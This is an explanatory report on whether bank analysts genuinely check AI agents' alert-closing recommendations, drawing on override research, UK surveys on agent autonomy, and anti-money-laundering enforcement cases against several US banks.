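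In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) followed 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could override the results and hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception when, for example, a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available.

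After firms introduced the hiring test, the workers they hired stayed longer. But given similar applicants, managers who overruled the test more often hired workers who left sooner. Managers sometimes passed over an applicant the test rated green and hired that person later, and these workers tended to stay longer than the lower-rated yellow applicants hired ahead of them. The managers seem to have overruled the test largely out of bias or error, even if some knew something useful.

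Overrides help only if managers know something relevant that the test missed, and act on that knowledge often enough to outweigh the times they act on mere preference. A firm could compare results by manager and give more freedom to those whose overrides turn out well.

Some people can be much better than others at overriding an algorithm, and an average across everyone would hide them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could depart from an algorithm's advice on bail. When they did, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The other 10 per cent did better, and seemed more likely to be using relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

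A bank can make the same comparison for analysts who escalate against the agent's advice. If a third of one analyst's escalations warrant a report and almost none of another's do, the first analyst probably knows something that should go into the agent's instructions. To compare analysts who close cases against the agent's advice, the bank would first have to review the files again.

### Why a low override rate can mean two things

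An override rate alone is little guide to whether people were right to override. A hospital study, *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014), examined warnings that appeared when doctors prescribed drugs. Doctors overrode about 77 per cent of the allergy warnings and 78 per cent of the warnings about patients' kidney function. Reviewers who checked a sample judged 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 per cent of the kidney ones.

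The same problem arises when the rate is low. The invented bank's agent recommends 9,000 closures a month, of which 60 are wrong. The table compares four ways of reviewing these recommendations.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Override rate | Wrong closures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error and makes no needless objections | 60 | 0.7% | 0 |
| Rejects 60 files at random | 60 | 0.7% | about 60 |
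| Approves everything | 0 | 0% | 60 |
| Catches 40 per cent of errors and objects needlessly to 5 per cent of the rest | 471 | 5.2% | 36 |

A manager couldn't rank the four reviewers from their override rates alone. The first two have the same rate, but one is perfect and the other is useless. The last reviewer's rate looks troublesome by comparison, yet that reviewer removes 24 more errors than the one who approves everything.

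A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the analysts may have stopped checking. A bank can tell which only by measuring how well the analysts detect errors, independently of how often errors occur.

### How to check whether approvals are real

Hsu and colleagues list the evidence they would accept that people are really approving an agent's actions. It includes how long approvals take, how often people edit or reject proposals, whether the screen shows which record an action will affect and with what consequences, and the quality of the reviews in a sample. Even an independent assessor would need the bank's own approval logs, because a lab test can't reproduce a particular team's habits. Hsu and colleagues propose these measures but don't report results from a working bank.

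Review time is the easiest measure to collect. The bank should look at the full range of times, because an average can mislead. An analyst who approves nine files in 20 seconds each and spends 47 minutes on the tenth averages five minutes a file. Twenty seconds may be enough to dismiss a sanctions match with the wrong birth year, but not to read three months of restaurant takings. The log should also show whether the analyst opened the account history, since an analyst who knows about a minimum time can leave a file open without reading it.

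Edit and rejection rates also need interpretation, because an analyst who changes "utilise" to "use" in every summary will have a high edit rate even if they check no facts. The bank should count changes to a fact, a reason or the recommendation. It should also count how often an analyst sends work back to the agent, or it will miss objections that end in agreement. Daya, Dunlap and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance*, recorded human retries this way for 49 changes to banking software. They work for the company that sells the platform, and programmers' retries are only a model for how a bank might keep its records.

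Seeded test cases measure detection directly. In the version Hsu and colleagues describe, the tester plants a materially wrong proposal, and the software intercepts it before it can take effect. For alerts, this means a fictional customer can never become the subject of a real SAR, and investigators don't spend time on planted cases that analysts correctly escalate.

Small numbers limit what the bank can conclude. If its analysts catch 20 of 50 planted cases, the best estimate of their detection rate is 40 per cent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 28 to 54 per cent. With ten analysts, that is only five cases each, far too few to judge any of them. The bank would need most of a year to collect 50 cases per analyst, so it should use the early results to judge the team and its working conditions.

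The planted cases can also be faulty. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* set out a safety test in advance, and the models passed it only because of an error in the data. The error was found when a simple rule was put through the same test. A bank can check its planted cases the same way, by applying a crude rule such as "escalate anything above $50,000". If the rule catches nearly all of them, the cases are probably too easy to show much about the analysts.

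Even good planted cases contain only the kinds of crime their author thought of, so the bank also needs to re-review real closed alerts with the earlier answers hidden. Part of the sample should come from the fastest approvals. If these contain no more errors than the slow ones, the analysts may be quick because the files are simple. Errors are so rare that the reviewer will need hundreds of files from each group and several months to detect a difference.

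### How autonomous firms say their AI is

In their joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked firms how much they let AI agents do alone. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives their answers. A firm could appear in more than one row.

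| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The 2 per cent figure, or about two firms, doesn't mean that people approve everything at the other 98 per cent. The second row doesn't mention approval, so it could include an agent that closes low-risk alerts by itself under a written policy. At most 9 per cent of firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive activities such as starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. Firms may not have counted closing an alert as a sensitive activity, since the customer never hears about it.

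CIO Dive reports that a June 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 per cent of those firms gave them autonomy. The two surveys asked different firms, but the gap between 2 and 93 per cent is probably due more to differences in what counted as autonomy.

The new 2 per cent figure is a share of firms, so it is not directly comparable with the regulators' 2024 survey, in which 2 per cent of AI uses were fully autonomous, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

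All these answers describe how firms have set up their agents, or how they believe they have. A firm that ticked "support people's decisions" but whose staff approve by reflex would belong further down the table under the behavioural test that Hsu and colleagues propose. Many firms may not know whether their staff do this. Only about half of the 105 firms reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their AI systems, although 94 per cent had a firm-wide policy, principles or standards.

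The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes discussions in late 2025 at which participants questioned whether the idea of a "human in the loop" could still work as agents become more common. Several wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring the output of whole systems. However, 81 per cent of firms in the 2026 survey relied on the vendor's assurances and contracts for their most important bought-in systems. A vendor can test its agent before selling it, but how carefully analysts check the agent's work depends on the bank's own queues, targets and staffing.

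## What enforcement cases show about failures of authority

Unlike most surveys and logs, enforcement cases often record who objected to a weak control and who went ahead anyway, because investigators can demand a bank's emails, minutes and test reports, and many banks admit to a detailed account of events when they settle.

Authorities write these accounts only about firms that failed, so the accounts can't show how often an arrangement fails. Senior managers control the compliance budget at nearly every bank, for example, including those that have stayed out of trouble. To test whether tight budgets cause failures, one would have to compare failure rates at banks with tight and generous budgets, and a handful of penalties among more than 12,000 institutions that file SARs is too few for that. But one failure is enough to refute a claim that a safeguard is sufficient. Two of the banks below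 tested for missed cases, found many, and kept the settings that had missed them, so testing alone isn't sufficient.

Bad rules probably also get disproportionate attention. A threshold that stays too high for five years leaves memos and test results, while an analyst who wrongly closes a case leaves one short file that few people will reopen.

### Releasing a correct alert

State Street, a Boston bank, paid pensions on behalf of employers, and one of the pensioners lived in Iran. According to a notice published in May 2019 by OFAC, the US sanctions office, the bank's screening software flagged each of 45 payments to this person between 2012 and 2015. Each time, employees reviewed the alert and released the money. The payments came to $11,365. OFAC issued a formal finding of violation but did not fine the bank.

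The software had flagged the payments, and the employees had the power to stop them. They apparently lacked knowledge of sanctions, since the bank later sent such alerts to its specialists. Requiring a second approval from a colleague with the same training might well have added another 45 signatures without stopping any payments.

The harm stayed small because each mistake released only one payment. It took 45 mistakes to release them all, and any one of the employees could have stopped the series.

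### Rabobank's Verified List

Rabobank National Association, the Dutch bank's Californian subsidiary, pleaded guilty in February 2018. The Justice Department described a "Verified List" of customers whose alerts needed no further review, even if their activity was suspicious or had changed since the bank verified them. The policy ran from 2009 to 2012, and managers told employees to add accounts to the list aggressively. Meanwhile, branches near the Mexican border took in hundreds of millions of dollars in cash that the bank couldn't trace.

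At Rabobank, the managers who wanted fewer investigations also controlled the list of exempt customers. At the invented bank, the compliance officer approves exemptions that other people propose. Separating those roles wouldn't have helped at Rabobank, because the pressure to exempt customers came from more senior managers.

The bank demoted or dismissed two employees who were ready to contradict its executives' account of the programme. It pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and forfeited $368.7 million. A former manager of its money-laundering investigations had already made his own agreement with prosecutors. The plea concerned hiding the weaknesses from examiners, so the forfeiture was not a penalty for keeping a bad exemption list.

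### U.S. Bank's alert caps

In a settlement that the Justice Department announced the same month, U.S. Bank's parent company accepted that from 2009 to 2014 the bank had directly capped the number of alerts based on how many staff were available to review them.

A cap on alerts works like a threshold that rises when more customers match the rules. Suppose the invented bank can review 10,000 alerts a month and sets its cap there. If 12,000 customers match its rules in December, the system drops the 2,000 it ranks lowest. If 15,000 match in January, it drops 5,000, including some it would have kept in December. Nobody has proposed or approved a looser rule for January, so there is no proposal to review under change control.

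In late 2011, employees tested activity below the alert threshold and found that between 30 and 80 per cent of what they reviewed led to a SAR, but the bank stopped the testing. Bank officials also concealed the caps from the OCC, so the one outsider with the power to object did not know about them.

After the bank changed its system, it applied the new settings to the previous six months of transactions. That produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 SARs, or about one SAR for every 11 alerts. A much smaller share of alerts led to SARs than in the earlier tests, perhaps because the tests covered only transactions just below the old alert threshold, while the new settings also flagged transactions further below it.

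Four authorities imposed penalties totaling $613 million. In 2020, FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000 personally. Regulators and his own staff had warned him about the caps, and one internal memo described the compliance staff as "stretched dangerously thin". He was the right person to tell, but nothing obliged him to accept their advice or explain to anyone why he hadn't.

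### TD Bank's flat budget

At TD Bank, managers controlled the money for improvements. The bank's US business pleaded guilty in October 2024, and the Justice Department described a budget policy that employees called the "flat cost paradigm". Under this policy, spending was not supposed to grow from year to year, although the bank's profits and risks did. From 2014 to 2022, the bank made no substantial changes to its monitoring scenarios, the rules that pick out suspicious patterns, despite repeated concerns from regulators and its internal auditors.

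The bank had no monitoring scenarios for some kinds of payment, so analysts had no alerts to review for them. Between January 2018 and April 2024, about 92 per cent of its transaction volume, worth some $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. A few employees took part, so better scenarios wouldn't have dealt with everything.

The OCC found "significant, long-standing, systemic breakdowns" in TD's monitoring, and listed governance, staffing and independent testing among the weak areas. TD neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings, although it pleaded guilty in the criminal case. ETV Bharat's *US Hits Bank Of America With $1.2 Billion Fine* (2026) puts TD's settlement at about $3 billion, while IBTimes Australia's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures* gives $1.3 billion, which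 is FinCEN's penalty alone.

Change control does little to prevent this kind of failure because it starts only when somebody proposes a change. If people know there is no money for changes, they may stop proposing them, and the records will show a stable system with no unauthorised edits. A bank therefore needs a fixed date by which someone must justify keeping each rule as it is.

A firm may promise regulators changes and then not make them. UBS Financial Services, a broker-dealer, paid FinCEN $14.5 million in 2018, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). In August 2026 it agreed to pay another $125 million, largely because it hadn't changed its programme after the first order, as Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* (2026) explains.

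### Bank of America's 20 points

On 13 October 2026, three parts of the US Treasury penalised Bank of America for failures that included a badly set threshold, too few staff and a compliance recommendation overridden in favour of a valued customer. In its settlement with FinCEN, the bank admitted wilful violations from at least January 2018 to July 2025. In civil cases under the Bank Secrecy Act, "wilful" includes recklessness, so the admission doesn't mean the bank intended to help launderers.

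The central failure was in the bank's own monitoring system, Event Processor. According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026), the system generally didn't send individual alerts to investigators. It gave each alert points, grouped the alerts by customer, and opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. Some high-risk factors earned a single point. If deposits just under $10,000 had been one of these, the hypothetical restaurant would have needed 20 such alerts in 13 months before an investigator saw any of them.

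According to FinCEN, the threshold of 20 was originally set by "stakeholder judgment" and stayed in place until December 2023. When Bank of America tested it, between 38 and 45 per cent of the groups that scored just below 20 warranted a SAR. At that rate, a sample of 200 would have contained about 80 such cases, enough to show without better statistics that the threshold was too high. The invented bank's reviewers, by contrast, had to debate whether four cases in 200 were too many.

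In 2021 the bank recalibrated the system and, on balance, lowered the weights it gave to risk. It described the work in terms of "case load reduction" and a "permissible" loss of SARs. For most of the period the bank had no objective limit on missed cases, so the loss it considered permissible could depend on how many cases its staff could handle.

Two years later, another test had an unwelcome result. The global head of financial crimes at the time told a senior manager to repeat it, and the second test found that the system was "working as intended". Because the executive ordered a rerun of a test in which their own programme had done badly, this was much like when an analyst reruns an AI agent until it recommends closing the alert.

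After the bank lowered the threshold, a review of past activity found nearly 8,900 missed SARs covering almost $4 billion. The bank expected the new settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month and require 750 more staff, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). Legal 500 reports that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. At an assumed $150,000 each, 750 employees would cost about $112 million a year, so the old threshold could have saved hundreds of millions within a few years.

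Managers had another warning that required no sampling. For several years, outside events such as subpoenas and police inquiries prompted more than a third of the bank's investigations. A bank will always learn of some crimes this way, but such a large share suggests that its own system was missing a great deal.

The threshold also affected Merrill Lynch, the group's brokerage, which had delegated most of its anti-money-laundering compliance to the bank and relied on the same scoring. Merrill paid the Securities and Exchange Commission $7.5 million over SARs it failed to file between April 2020 and September 2024, without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. Merrill was still legally responsible for reporting, but in practice the bank's system determined which Merrill customers were investigated.

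### Clearances that became rules

*What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) describes two other settings at Bank of America that worked as exemptions. In the first, the system automatically released a payment if its alert matched criteria that an analyst had earlier cleared as a false positive. A State Street employee who misjudged a payment released only that payment, but a Bank of America analyst who made the same mistake could also have released later payments that matched the same criteria, without anyone reading their alerts.

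Reusing a clearance saves a lot of work, since the same harmless customer may trigger the same false match every week. A second person should confirm a clearance before the system reuses it, as with an agent's memory of past cases. The clearance should also expire when the sanctions list or the customer's details change.

The second setting gave certain exempt customers zero points for risk factors related to structuring and cash machines. The exemption probably refers to a US rule under which a bank needn't report every large cash transaction by some established businesses. That rule doesn't excuse the bank from reporting suspicious activity by the same businesses, but somebody had used it as a reason not to look for such activity.

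OFAC found 475 apparent sanctions violations by a bank between September 2021 and April 2025, and Legal 500 attributes them to problems that included poorly set alerts and late updates to watch lists. In an earlier settlement with the same bank, OFAC found that the bank had failed to take adequate action for more than two years after identifying a flaw in one of its screening tools. Someone in the sanctions compliance office knew about the flaw, which suggests that the office lacked the power, or the will, to get it fixed.

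### The 18 to 44 per cent that went no further

Two articles from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, both dated 9 November 2026, give different versions of a statistic from the OCC's part of the case. Crowley and Priamursky cite page 3 of the OCC's order for the finding that, from 2019 to 2023, between 18 and 44 per cent of the suspicious activity the system captured never went to an investigator. The firm's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026) instead reports that the bank filed no SAR for 18 to 44 per cent of potentially suspicious activity.

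The first version is more likely to be accurate, because it cites a page of the order and fits a system that held back any group with fewer than 20 points. The second may also be literally true, since activity that nobody investigates seldom leads to a report, but it makes the bank look worse than the evidence supports. Some of that activity would have been harmless. If 40 per cent of it had deserved a SAR, as in the tests just below the threshold, the bank would have missed reports on roughly 7 to 18 per cent of what its system captured. The real share was probably lower, because groups far below 20 points were presumably less suspicious than those just below the threshold.

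According to Lowenstein Sandler, reports were missing because the automated system created no case for some activity that was suspicious enough to need one, and because the bank had too few investigators for the cases it did open. Crowley and Priamursky add that 200,000 alerts had no assigned investigator in 2024.

That backlog came after the bank lowered its threshold, and the two may be connected. The old setting mostly hid the lack of staff because the system never created the extra work. Once the bank corrected the setting, the work appeared in a countable queue. A backlog of that size is a serious failure, but an examiner can find it more easily than 200,000 alerts that stay below the threshold.

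The OCC had already issued a *Consent Order* (2024) against the bank that December. Vixio's *Latest Payments News* quotes the agency's finding of a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds for opening investigations. More than a year later, the bank was still failing to escalate alerts, and the OCC concluded that the compliance officer and staff lacked sufficient expertise and training. The bank had known for years that suspicious activity wasn't reaching its investigators, according to IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties After Regulators Identify Serious Anti-Money Laundering* (2026).

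### A large and valued client

Some activity did reach the compliance department, but its view did not prevail. Between October 2020 and May 2025, two online car auction businesses received more than 680,000 money orders worth over $660 million. Many had consecutive numbers and round amounts. They formed about 220,000 suspicious groups averaging $3,000, close to the amount at which the seller of a money order must identify a buyer who pays cash. The pattern matched a known scheme in which launderers buy cars with criminal money and export them.

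Event Processor covered such deposits poorly and didn't distinguish money orders from other instruments. Even so, by 2022 one of the two customers had been the subject of more than 100 money-laundering cases. That year, compliance staff, who also couldn't establish where the customer's money came from, recommended closing its accounts. The team managing the relationship objected, calling the customer "a large and valued client". In March 2023 the bank instead adopted a plan to reduce the risk.

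Keeping the customer may have been acceptable. Legal 500 notes FinCEN's view that a bank can respond with closer monitoring or limits on particular products. But the risks continued even after staff had taken the matter to the compliance officer and the head of the business line, and the suspicious money orders kept arriving for two years after the plan.

As far as FinCEN's published findings show, the relationship team had no formal right to override compliance, but it had a commercial argument and colleagues willing to listen to it. A firm can reduce that influence by letting the business side supply facts about a customer but not vote on the outcome, and by requiring anyone who rejects a recommendation to close an account to write down and sign their reason. It should also set a date for checking whether the alternative to closure has worked, and close the account if it hasn't.

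### What the bank paid

FinCEN credits the OCC's $750 million penalty against its own $1.2 billion penalty, but OFAC's penalty is separate. Crowley and Priamursky wrongly count the payments to both the OCC and OFAC as parts of the $1.2 billion. According to MundoNow's *Bank of America Fine Tops $1.21 Billion Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026), the bank owes $750 million to the OCC, the remaining $450 million under FinCEN's order, and another $11,662,930 to OFAC, for a total of $1,211,662,930.

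Bank of America must also work with a third party to look for unreported activity in past transactions and pay for independent reviews of its monitoring, according to NDTV Profit's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty*. The bank responded that it had invested billions of dollars in technology, had thousands of employees fighting financial crime, and was far along in correcting the problems.

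### Who could have stopped it

| Bank | Where authority failed | Who could have changed the outcome | How long | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Street | Individual decisions | Employees reviewing the alerts | 2012–2015 | None |
| Rabobank N.A. | Rule: the Verified List | Compliance managers and executives | 2009–2012 | $368.7 million |
| U.S. Bank | Rule set to fit resources: alert caps | Senior risk and compliance officers | 2009–2014 | $613 million |
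| TD Bank | Resources: a flat budget, so rules stayed the same | Senior executives | 2014–2022 for the scenarios | About $3 billion |
| Bank of America | Rule, resources and the decision to keep a customer | Heads of compliance and of the business line | At least 2018–2025 | $1.21 billion |

The penalties depend on a bank's size, its cooperation and whether it misled its supervisor, as well as on how serious the failure was, so they are less informative than the roles of the people involved. At the four banks with large penalties, the analysts who read alerts could not have fixed the main fault, however carefully they worked. At three of them, U.S. Bank, TD and Bank of America, somebody had tested or audited the monitoring and reported that it was missing too much.

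A budget limits authority even though no table of permissions lists it. An analyst may be free to escalate any case, but if the investigators can take only 1,000 cases a month, escalations beyond that have to wait. The compliance officer may be allowed to lower a threshold, but can't do so responsibly without people to read the new alerts. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the officer has formal authority over the rule, while whoever sets the headcount has much of the real authority.

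A bank could make this limit visible by requiring the officer to state what each budget would leave undone. At the invented bank, the officer would tell the board that refusing two more analysts means raising the cash threshold and losing about 50 reports a month. The directors might still refuse, but the decision would be recorded as theirs. At U.S. Bank and Bank of America, compliance and risk executives instead adjusted the monitoring to fit the staff they had, and reports went unfiled as a result.

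None of these cases is known to have involved an AI agent that recommended what to do with an alert. Rabobank's and U.S. Bank's failures ended years before such agents existed, and TD's involved conventional scenarios. Crowley and Priamursky consider it unclear whether Bank of America used AI, and the faulty systems they describe followed fixed rules. The cases therefore don't show whether analysts defer too readily to a persuasive AI agent.

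The enforcement cases are better evidence about the pressures under which a bank would install an AI agent. If an agent could have done most of the work on Bank of America's 16,000 extra investigations, the bank would have had less reason to keep its threshold high. But when the queue grew, the bank could also have adjusted a new setting, the confidence level at which the agent may close a case alone.
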